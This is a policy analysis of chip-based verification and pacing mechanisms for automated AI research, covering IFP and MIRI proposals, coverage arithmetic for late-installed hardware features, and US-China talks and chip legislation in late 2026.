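In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to IFP's summary, they argued that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would bring serious risks, and that having the option to pace would help. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation. It found the other two claims harder to test but couldn't rule them out.

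IFP thinks the word "pacing" is vague and proposes a more definite version, in which officials and companies would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff out of that research and into work such as running existing models for customers, building new applications, making AI safer or making society more resilient. IFP doesn't claim that it is time to do this, but it wants CAISI to draw up guidelines now because an acceleration might leave no time later. It adds that paced AI research could still be much faster than today's.

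Chan and colleagues suggest a wider set of measures. Governments could let a company continue automated research only if it monitors that research adequately, or could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They could plan with data-centre operators how to pause particular research jobs in an emergency, and allocate compute to safety research and to uses such as finding treatments for neglected diseases. A limit on capabilities would apply whether progress came from more chips or better ideas, but someone would have to measure capabilities inside the company, often before any outsider had used the model.

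Chan and colleagues worry about abuse as well. A government with badly designed powers could slow down every company except its favourite.

The most obvious objection is that research and deployment use the same chips. A company with 100,000 chips might use 40,000 for research and 60,000 to serve customers. If a government capped its total at 50,000, the company could keep all 40,000 research chips and leave 10,000 for customers. It would lose a great deal of revenue and might eventually be unable to pay for its research, but it might accept that if it expected to gain an enormous advantage within two years. Research output would halve, as described above, only if the company cut research and deployment in proportion. To be sure of reducing research, the government would have to set the cap below 40,000, which might leave no chips for customers.

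A cap on total chips is therefore a crude tool for a government that wants people to keep using AI. Under IFP's approach, the same company would keep all 100,000 chips and move, say, 30,000 of them from research to customers and safety work. Research would lose three quarters of both its AI labour and its experiments, and customers would get better service. Because the chips are interchangeable, the company could make this change quickly, without building anything, and reverse it just as quickly. The limit would therefore last only as long as somebody was checking.

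Some of the uses IFP wants to encourage would also help research. Making models cheaper to run lets more people use them, but Tadepalli identifies this kind of efficiency as the likely bottleneck on an explosion, and suggests that a policymaker who wants to slow AI should target it first. On the central estimate, returns would have to fall by only about 6 percent to rule out an explosion in the model, but at the top of the 95 percent interval the figure is about 60 percent. It is hard to see how anyone would enforce a limit on efficiency gains without watching the research itself. A chip rule can reduce the number of AI researchers looking for these gains, but it can't undo the gains they have already found.

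Safety research raises a similar difficulty because it needs AI labour and experiments, and a method for making models follow instructions more reliably may also make them better researchers. Customers could do AI research too, including on behalf of the company that rented them the chips. Any boundary will leave some unclear cases. It could still slow down a company that wants to use most of its chips for automated research, but officials would need a good idea of how the large blocks of chips were being used.

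Within one country, companies' own records could supply much of that. Chan and colleagues want developers to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. The figures are meant mainly to improve estimates of *r*, but they would also show whether a company had moved its compute as promised. IFP thinks a government may be able to enforce domestic limits today, without new technology, by threatening legal action against companies that cheat.

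A limit on research compute would slow only the companies it covered. If American laboratories moved three quarters of their research chips to other work, the roughly tenfold American advantage in compute would shrink to about two and a half to one for research, assuming Chinese laboratories changed nothing. IFP expects rival governments to want more than each other's word before they accept such a limit. The proof would have to show whether chips were being used for research or for other work.

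## Can chips verify agreements that bind after arrival?

If at least two countries have powerful systems after transformative AI arrives, each may want limits on the others' research, deployment or military use, and will want proof of compliance. Verification therefore has the strongest case of the four roles for remaining useful after arrival. It also depends less than nonproliferation does on AI remaining expensive. An agreement between two large states concerns hundreds of thousands of chips, so it can still matter when a criminal group can run a dangerous model on a few dozen.

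Citing nuclear arms control, IFP argues that countries often won't sign an agreement they can't verify. Governments that wanted a reliable AI agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. With better verification tools, they could limit the most dangerous work and leave the rest alone. Without such tools, IFP warns, an agreement to pace AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

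Whether chips can supply the proof depends on what the parties have promised.

### No training run above a certain size

Suppose two countries agree that neither will train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A verifier has to add up every operation that went into each model, even if the developer did the work at several sites or over many months. The verifier also has to count work done abroad, because developers rent chips in other countries. IFP cites a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used cloud services to train its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

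On-chip metering would supply a signed total of each chip's computation, but that total alone wouldn't show which model the computation was for. The chips would also have to sign a digital fingerprint of the model at the start and end of each job, so that the verifier could connect the jobs. O'Gara and colleagues think hardware could also support reports on training data and techniques without giving outsiders the model itself.

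Verifiers could do some of this with existing chips. Cloud companies record who used how many chips and for how long. Workload classification software can also recognise training from signs such as power draw, network traffic and processor activity. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, in data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the method against people who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across several cloud companies.

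Even a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time would leave inspectors with a lot to do. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs, and the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of job, it will find 19 of the runs and raise 49 false alarms. Inspectors could probably follow up all 68 alarms, but the missed run might be the one that matters. Training is also getting harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the results, so much of the work looks like inference.

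Another method is to rerun a small random sample of a data centre's jobs and compare the results with its records. If 1 percent of the recorded jobs are false, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. IFP thinks an automated system could do this without showing the other side any sensitive data. However, the sample can include only recorded jobs, so no number of checks will find a training run on chips the developer never declared.

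### A limit on the share of compute for research

A promise to use no more than 25 percent of compute for AI research is much harder to check. The verifier needs to know the purpose of every large job, and the chip's calculations don't reveal it. An AI agent planning experiments uses a chip in much the same way as one planning a customer's holiday.

A company with 100,000 chips might use 20,000 for experiments, 30,000 to run AI researchers and 50,000 to serve customers. A perfect classifier would report 20 percent training and 80 percent inference, so the company would seem to be within the limit even though half of its chips were doing research.

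Network monitoring could help distinguish customer use from AI research, because answers to customers leave the data centre while AI researchers mostly work with machines inside it. A company could get around this by sending the researchers' output to a shell company that poses as a customer. Staff interviews, financial records and whistleblowers might expose the scheme, as they do in other kinds of fraud.

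The most promising way to check this commitment may be an AI inspector, one of several tools that IFP wants to develop. A trusted AI system would read sensitive records inside the company, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Unlike a meter, it could look at what the AI researchers were working on. But each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the inspector or fed it false records.

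The parties could also make a promise that is easier to check. They could allow research only at certain data centres, each with a fixed number of chips, and limit all other data centres to running approved models for outside customers. Chip licences could enforce the list of approved models. Verifiers would then mostly have to count chips and check models, although some AI researchers could still pose as customers.

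### A ceiling on deployed systems

Countries that fear each other's AI workforces might agree to limit how many systems each side runs. Copies of a model are hard to count because one group of chips can answer many users at once. Limiting the total computing capacity available for inference is easier.

Power meters could enforce a rough version of this limit today. Based on the cluster of 20,000 described earlier, an H100 draws at least 1.25 kilowatts, so a data centre that uses 100 megawatts for computing can run at most about 80,000 of them. The limit would need regular updates, since a new chip that does twice as much work per watt would double the number of systems a country could run. It would also restrict harmless computing. Ansari points out that no one can tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by power use alone, and that no published study gives a false-alarm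 rate for such monitoring.

Chips could also use attestation to show which model is running. A chip could sign the model's fingerprint along with a count of the work the chip has done, so a ceiling could apply only to the most capable models. But the fingerprint changes whenever the developer adjusts the model. A company that updates its products every week would have to register a new version every week, and somebody would have to test whether each version was still weak enough to be exempt.

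These measures would do little to control small military systems. A model that selects targets may need only a few chips, and governments are unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to the bases where those chips are kept. A ceiling could limit a country's capacity to run millions of AI workers, but it couldn't verify that an army had kept AI out of a particular weapon.

### Chips kept at declared sites

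All these checks depend on knowing where the chips are. The parties could promise to keep every advanced AI chip at a declared site. Verifying this requires a complete list of the chips and regular evidence that each one is still there.

Location verification can supply that evidence cheaply, but the verifier would need a trusted server at or near each site. The server can confirm that a chip is within 15 kilometres only if the chip's reply arrives within a tenth of a millisecond. Inspectors could get the same result by counting chips, checking serial numbers and sealing the racks, but they would have to keep coming back.

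Chips that stop replying are a problem for both methods, because they may have broken down or their owner may have moved them. If the owner of a million H100s moved 1 percent of them, it would have 10,000 chips to use in secret. An H100 can do roughly 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about half its rated speed, so 10,000 of them could train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a little over three weeks. Inspectors would need to see the broken chips before anyone threw them away.

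A country might also have chips that were never on the list. IFP says that technical verification can work only if each side is highly confident that the other has no large unreported data centres. It wants American intelligence agencies to look for these with satellites, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales, and the Commerce Department to keep a registry of American chips. None of this requires a rival's consent, so the work could start before an agreement and continue if one collapsed. IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the verification if governments need an agreement before better tools are ready.

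### How ready the tools are

Ansari's taxonomy rates each of its twenty mechanisms as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), still requiring research and development, or speculative. The ratings for five monitoring tools show how much depends on the operator's cooperation.

| Tool | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Deployable now | They don't cover chips that a developer runs itself |
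| Workload classification | Deployable now with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Customer checks | Near-term | Customers can divide their orders among providers |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| On-chip metering | Requires research and development | No working prototype |

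Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties most need are also the least mature. These include on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into the hardware. This is unsurprising because the mature tools come from commercial cloud computing, where operators already collect the data for billing, but a treaty has to work even when the operator's own government wants to deceive the verifier.

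On-chip metering could start with the counters that the H100 already has for operations, memory use and data transfers, but engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. A sturdier design would put about 10,000 tiny security blocks on each chip, each of which could stop part of the chip's work unless it had a valid licence. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

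The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which James Petrie and colleagues described in 2024. It places a second processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" checks all instructions and data going in and out, so it can count operations without double-counting and can enforce rules as well as report violations. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source security components, which experts from both sides could examine.

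The design would let the parties change the rules after the chips were in use. This matters a great deal for late agreements, because governments could install the chips before anyone knew which limits they would want, then load the rules once they had agreed on them after arrival. Whoever could change the rules would have a lot of power over the owners of the chips.

Progress since 2024 has been mostly theoretical. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that on-chip metering still lacked functional prototypes, and that nobody had published how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip. A single processor is also a single point of failure. IFP later wrote that most promising verification technologies had not reached the prototype stage, and that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world were working on them.

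Governments could already use inspectors and power meters to verify crude promises, such as switching off whole data centres. Selective promises, such as IFP's plan to move chips from dangerous research to other uses, would do less economic damage, but verifying them requires tools that don't exist yet. If governments began with a crude agreement, chip mechanisms that arrived years later could still be valuable because they would let the parties relax it.

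### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed plan for such an agreement comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council and would admit others over time.

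The draft bans new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit is very low. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times as much compute, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could keep using existing models and still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

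Under the draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one, so someone who owned them secretly couldn't quickly train anything the draft bans.

This calculation fails if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues use the older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> four years later, and the same 16 chips could train it in 18 days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify.

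Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, power use, inspections and informants, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Monitoring only new chips wouldn't be enough, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant features that could distinguish training from inference, so that the chips could be used more with fewer inspections.

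Verifying the research ban would rely mainly on monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on their work. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest banned research. If a country violated the agreement, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then escalate.

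The coalition would get to the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for more than this doesn't exist yet. They also list the plan's costs:

- Society would forgo the benefits of more capable AI.
- The United States would give up its technological lead.
- Verification might leak secrets.
- Companies and financial markets would lose money.
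- Governments could abuse their new powers, although Scher and colleagues think that the race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

The draft assumes that the halt comes before AI can automate much of AI research. Scher and colleagues write that once such systems exist, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. Interviews with a few thousand scientists would also miss most of the research if AI were doing it. AI already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision, so the draft may need those inference controls sooner than its timetable of gradual stages suggests.

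### Who would sign, and who would comply

Verification shows whether a country is complying with an agreement, but the country still needs a reason to sign it and to keep complying. A side has little reason to sign an agreement if it expects to win the race, or to comply with one after it has won.

The leader might still sign if the terms were good enough. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to either of two countries and losing is worth nothing. Both think the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and that the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning otherwise. Racing is then worth 56 to the leader and 24 to the follower. An agreement that gave them 70 and 30 would be better for both.

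Agreement is much harder if both countries are optimistic. If each thinks its own chance of winning is 70 percent, each values the race at 56. Together they want at least 112, but they have only 100 to divide. An agreement could satisfy both only if they put the risk of catastrophe above about 29 percent.

Even if countries agree on the odds, the leader may later have an incentive to cheat. If it signs an agreement that gives it 70 and then develops a system that would certainly win, it can get up to 100 by breaking the agreement. The follower can foresee this, so it has reason to doubt the leader's commitment from the start.

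Supporters of early agreements reply that countries should agree on limits and install the hardware while the outcome is still uncertain, so that the limits already bind when somebody pulls ahead. Forethought similarly argues that agreements to share power have to be prepared beforehand. O'Gara and colleagues think chip licensing in particular would give countries more confidence that others will comply, and so more reason to cooperate.

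Hardware may not firmly bind a government that has the chips on its own territory. Location checks, meters and attestation wouldn't stop it from expelling inspectors and cutting the connection. The other side would know at once but might not have long to respond. At the speed used above, 100,000 H100s could pass MIRI's upper limit in less than six hours and reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 23 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but they chose a more permissive plan than dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, because they wanted to preserve the safe uses of AI. If the coalition did dismantle both, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

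Licences would give the other side more time. Suppose each chip needed a licence from both governments every 30 days and ran at 1 percent of its normal speed without one, as in the RAND scheme. A month after a government broke the agreement, its 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000 unless its engineers had removed the locks. This could stop a long research effort, since fully automated research took at least 1.2 years to speed up tenfold in the earlier calculations. But a month would be too long if the government already had AI that could disarm its rivals in a week.

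Shorter permits would bind more tightly, but each government could then threaten to shut down the AI that the other's hospitals and banks relied on. So governments would probably insist on long permits or emergency exemptions, either of which would weaken the lock.

A government could also replace its locked chips with new ones. The agreement would have to cover every factory that makes advanced chips, and it would still favour the side with better access to those chips, currently the United States. Locks would therefore restrict China more than the United States unless the two countries monitored chip production together.

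Hardware is most useful to an agreement before anyone has a decisive advantage. It can slow a country that tries to get one and warn the others in time to respond, perhaps by resuming their own research. It can't do much to restrain a country that is already strong enough to seize the chip factories and ignore any response. If the arrival of transformative AI doesn't produce such a country, the same mechanisms can keep working for years afterwards, because each side would still lose something if the other stopped complying.

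### Plans and talks in late 2026

IFP wants the United States to start preparing now. It proposes a verification consortium, led jointly by CAISI and the AI industry, that would decide what countries should be able to verify and by when, and would fund the tools. Researchers struggle to get hardware to test their ideas on. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.

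The consortium would also run a cheating contest. Each team would get a cluster of less than a megawatt, enough for at most 800 H100s, and make mock agreements about how to use it. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest would supply some of the evidence that Ansari finds missing, since the contestants would be trying to fool the tools.

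IFP's largest verification project is a fully verifiable data centre, which would show whether all the components work together on advanced AI at a reasonable cost. Intelligence agencies would try to evade its checks. IFP expects a complete prototype to require a series of pilot projects. A successful prototype would mainly prove that the approach works at a willing site, and China would still have to accept the same equipment in its own data centres.

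American and Chinese officials have started to talk about AI, but they have not publicly discussed verification. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported for the Associated Press that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue that would continue in November. The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), give the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The American statement calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

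Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail on the dialogue's aims. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents. A country can do all of this without letting anyone inspect its chips.

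The main result American officials announced from Shenzhen concerned military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work in practice, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

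Chips could hardly verify a promise that officers will use their own judgment when a model makes a recommendation. A chip might sign a record of which model ran and when, but the record can't show whether an officer thought about the recommendation or approved it automatically. An agreement on specific actions, such as the steps before a missile launch, might be easier to check through military procedures than through computing hardware.

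Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, without saying what they would cover or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). But he has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which would make it awkward for him to accept foreign inspectors. IFP wants the dialogue to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. That would be a natural next step, but it goes well beyond what either government has announced.

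American companies that signed a voluntary White House accord are preparing for another kind of outside check. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors could gain useful experience inside AI companies. But Chinese officials would have little reason to trust their findings, because the American companies choose and pay the auditors.

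The dispute over chips pulls the two countries in the other direction. Washington tightened its controls on chips and remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. IFP favours even tighter controls, which it thinks could raise America's compute advantage from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold. It argues that a larger lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations and more time to manage the risks. But that lead would also give the United States less reason to accept limits, and China more reason to doubt that the Americans would keep to them.

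O'Gara and colleagues suggest a possible bargain in which China accepts verification in return for better chips. If American officials could reliably monitor what chips were doing, they would have less need to keep them out of rival countries. But O'Gara and colleagues caution that officials might need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before they relaxed any controls. China's interest in buying may also be fading. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own.

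## Can mechanisms installed late still cover enough chips?

Chips already running in data centres when manufacturers start adding a mechanism will keep working without it, and the later manufacturers start, the more of these chips there will be. Whether a late mechanism is still useful depends on how quickly new chips outnumber old ones and on how many chips without the mechanism someone needs to do harm.

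### Where the years go

The first step is research, which Ansari estimates will take 18 months to 4 years, a figure that comes from a January 2024 CNAS report by Aarne and colleagues. They thought a firmware update with weak security might take only months, but hardware able to resist a hostile government would take four to eight years.

Engineers then have to wait for a new chip design before they can add a finished feature. Nvidia releases a new data-centre design every one to two years, so engineers who just miss one may wait up to two years. They can avoid the wait by changing the firmware of existing chips or attaching a separate device to the server.

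Legislation can take as long as engineering. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. It passed a House committee in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported, but it still wasn't law in early December. An agency that already has legal authority can act faster. BIS's November rule, for example, took effect the day it was published. But agencies also delay. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that BIS dropped the previous administration's framework for chip exports about 18 months before it had a replacement. Lawmakers and engineers can work at the same time, so the total delay can be shorter than the sum of the two.

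A new chip takes about a year after going on sale to replace its predecessors in production. Nvidia's Blackwell chips largely replaced the H100 and H200 in the company's sales during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

Replacing the chips already in data centres is slower. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, which keep the same chips in use for several years. Aarne and colleagues allowed four years for wide deployment. Fitting FlexHEG devices to existing servers might take two to four years if the work went smoothly.

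Oversight at the data centre doesn't require replacing any hardware. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The US government could cover most of the world's compute within months by requiring those five to report how they use their chips. Officials would have to rely on the companies' own records, which are easier to falsify than a signed report from a secure chip.

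### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Suppose the world has an amount of compute *C* on the day every new chip starts to have the feature. Total compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and nobody retires any chips. After *t* years the total is *Cg*<sup>*t*</sup>, but the amount without the feature is still *C*. The uncovered share is therefore *C* divided by *Cg*<sup>*t*</sup>, or *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>, and the covered share is

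1 − *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>

If compute grows 2.5-fold each year, the feature covers 60 percent of it after one year, 84 percent after two and 94 percent after three.

The latest estimates are close to that rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports in November 2026 that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed base, meaning the stock of chips already in use, eventually grows at that rate too. An earlier estimate, summarised in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), was 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval from 2.7 to 4.1.

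Newer chips have improved even more at running AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. Epoch AI estimates that global capacity for this kind of inference grew 4.6-fold in a year. A feature built into new chips would therefore cover a given share of inference capacity sooner than the same share of total computing power.

| Yearly growth | Covered after one year | After two years | After three years | Time to reach 90 percent |
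|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (an invented slowdown) | 33 percent | 56 percent | 70 percent | 5.7 years |
| 2.6 times (compute, latest year) | 62 percent | 85 percent | 94 percent | 2.4 years |
| 3.3 times (compute, January estimate) | 70 percent | 91 percent | 97 percent | 1.9 years |
| 4.6 times (capacity for running agents) | 78 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent | 1.5 years |

At 2.6-fold annual growth, coverage would reach 98 percent in the four years that Aarne and colleagues allowed for deployment. If 85 percent is enough, deployment takes only two years, and the whole schedule shortens from 5.5–8 years to 3.5–6 years.

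That is the best case, because manufacturers can't add a feature to every new chip overnight. If half of the chips sold in the first year had it, and all chips sold after that, coverage at 2.6-fold growth would be 31 percent after one year, 73 percent after two and 90 percent after three. Coverage would also depend on which companies took part. Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60 percent of AI computing power. If only Nvidia adopted the feature, adding it to all its new chips from the start, and its share stayed at 60 percent, coverage would be about 51 percent after two years and could never exceed 60 percent.

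A firmware update that reached half of the old chips at the start would also raise coverage, to 81 percent after one year and 93 percent after two. Reporting duties on the five largest owners would help even more. If every new chip elsewhere had the feature, only the old chips that those five companies didn't own would be outside the system, and they would make up 11 percent of total compute after one year and 4 percent after two.

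### What the uncovered chips can still do

The old chips become a smaller share of the total, but they keep working, and their owners can do more with them as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same chips can do nine times as much after two years as they could when the mechanism was introduced. The covered chips gain just as much, so the old chips' share of the world's useful AI work still falls to 15 percent.

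A late start also leaves more chips without the feature. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the installed base in January 2026 at over 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as several H100s. If the base grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 39 million in January 2027 and 264 million in January 2029. If every new chip had the feature starting on either date, 85 percent of compute would be covered two years later. But starting in 2029 would leave nearly seven times as much compute uncovered as starting in 2027, until the older chips wore out or somebody retrofitted them.

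A secret project needs only a tiny part of an installed base of 264 million H100 equivalents. After two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, about 1,100 H100s could match the 10,000 now needed to train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a little over three weeks. Even a mechanism that covered 99.9 percent of the base would miss 264,000 H100 equivalents, enough for more than 200 such projects. Late coverage would therefore fail to stop secret projects unless officials could find nearly every old chip by other means.

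Covering a high share of chips may be enough for an agreement between rival states. Two countries with equal amounts of compute might agree to use no more than a quarter of it for AI research. If 85 percent of each country's compute is covered, a country that cheated could add at most the remaining 15 percent to its research. It would then have 60 percent more research compute than it had promised. That could be a serious advantage over several years, but if the other country found out, it could more than match the increase by moving its own chips back to research. A year later, with 94 percent coverage, the possible gain would be about 25 percent. A looser limit would need less coverage, while a ban on all large training runs would need almost complete coverage.

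These shares have to be high in each country separately. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, about 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If every chip outside China had the feature and none inside did, worldwide coverage would be about 90 percent, but American officials would learn nothing about Chinese compliance. China makes some of its own chips, so an American rule alone can't close this gap.

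### How arrival could change the pace

Transformative AI might speed up coverage. If AI designs better chips and helps build factories, installed compute may grow much faster than now. If it grew fivefold each year, a feature on every new chip would cover 80 percent of compute after one year and 96 percent after two.

Growth could also slow, because chips need fast memory, electricity and a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the leading laboratories have expanded their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. They can't do that forever, so to keep up the pace the industry would eventually have to produce chips faster, even though its capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI also sees some signs that growth is slowing, although the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect the wait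 for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

A shortage of memory would delay coverage because factories would finish fewer new chips and owners would keep their old ones longer. A shortage of electricity slows growth, but it also encourages owners to replace old chips with ones that do more work per watt. Suppose a data centre can't get more power, so it replaces half of its chips with new ones that do three times as much work for the same electricity. Its compute doubles, and the new chips supply 75 percent of it. If it had doubled its compute by adding new chips without removing any, the new chips would supply only 50 percent.

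If AI research accelerates through software alone, chip production may not change much at first. In the middle case of the earlier calculations, with *r* at 1.39, automated research takes 1.9 years to speed up tenfold. If every new chip had the feature from the first day of full automation, and compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the feature would cover about 84 percent of compute by then. So a mechanism ready to ship at the start could still restrain much of the later research, unlike one that needed four more years of development.

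Faster software progress would make the old chips more dangerous. If software efficiency grew tenfold each year, they would do 100 times as much after two years, and producing more new chips would not reduce that.

### Finding a chip by how fast it replies

Location verification has gone further in practice than any other chip mechanism, partly because it can run as software. Nvidia's version, called Fleet Intelligence, came out in December 2025. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, it uses the security functions of the company's latest chips and measures communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. Nvidia planned it first for Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

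Because of these delays, the maximum distance is usually well above the true one. Suppose a chip is 1,000 kilometres from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the round trip takes about 10 milliseconds, and network equipment might add another 5. The verifier has to allow for a signal that travelled at full light speed, so a reply after 15 milliseconds proves only that the chip is within 2,250 kilometres. A cheat can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is, because the signal can't travel faster than light. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* expresses doubt that the method can locate a chip more precisely than the country it is in.

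That is often precise enough for export controls. In 2026, Blackwell servers that Gigabyte had shipped to a customer in Malaysia reportedly turned up in a data centre in Shanghai, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A server in Malaysia could have detected the move by timing the chips' replies, provided the chips were running the software and stayed connected.

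Location checks based on timing miss chips that lack the software or never go online. They also don't show who is using a chip, so they would not have flagged the chips that Chinese companies rented in neighbouring countries.

### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool for managing data centres. In early November 2026, Nvidia made it a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

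The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if each has the computing power of three H100s, they make up only about 2 percent of the installed base in January 2026, and a smaller share of the larger base at the end of that year. The new requirement should increase coverage, but it doesn't apply to American companies, which own most of the world's AI compute.

It is also unclear how much officials will see. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) reported in early November that the software doesn't share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government by default. Nvidia's announcement describes it as a way for customers to verify where their chips are when BIS audits them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia hasn't said what will happen to a company that refuses. For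 now, the system mainly helps honest customers prove they still have their chips. Nvidia will also continue physical inspections, which can show why a chip has stopped reporting.

Still, the change was quick. Nvidia and other members of an industry group had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Less than a year after the software came out, Nvidia was requiring it for a whole class of customers. Political will may therefore be a bigger obstacle than engineering for mechanisms that need only software.

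### The bills in Congress

In December 2026, Congress was close to making location checks a legal requirement. Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill:

- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a banned user.
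- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely. A House committee approved an earlier version by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).
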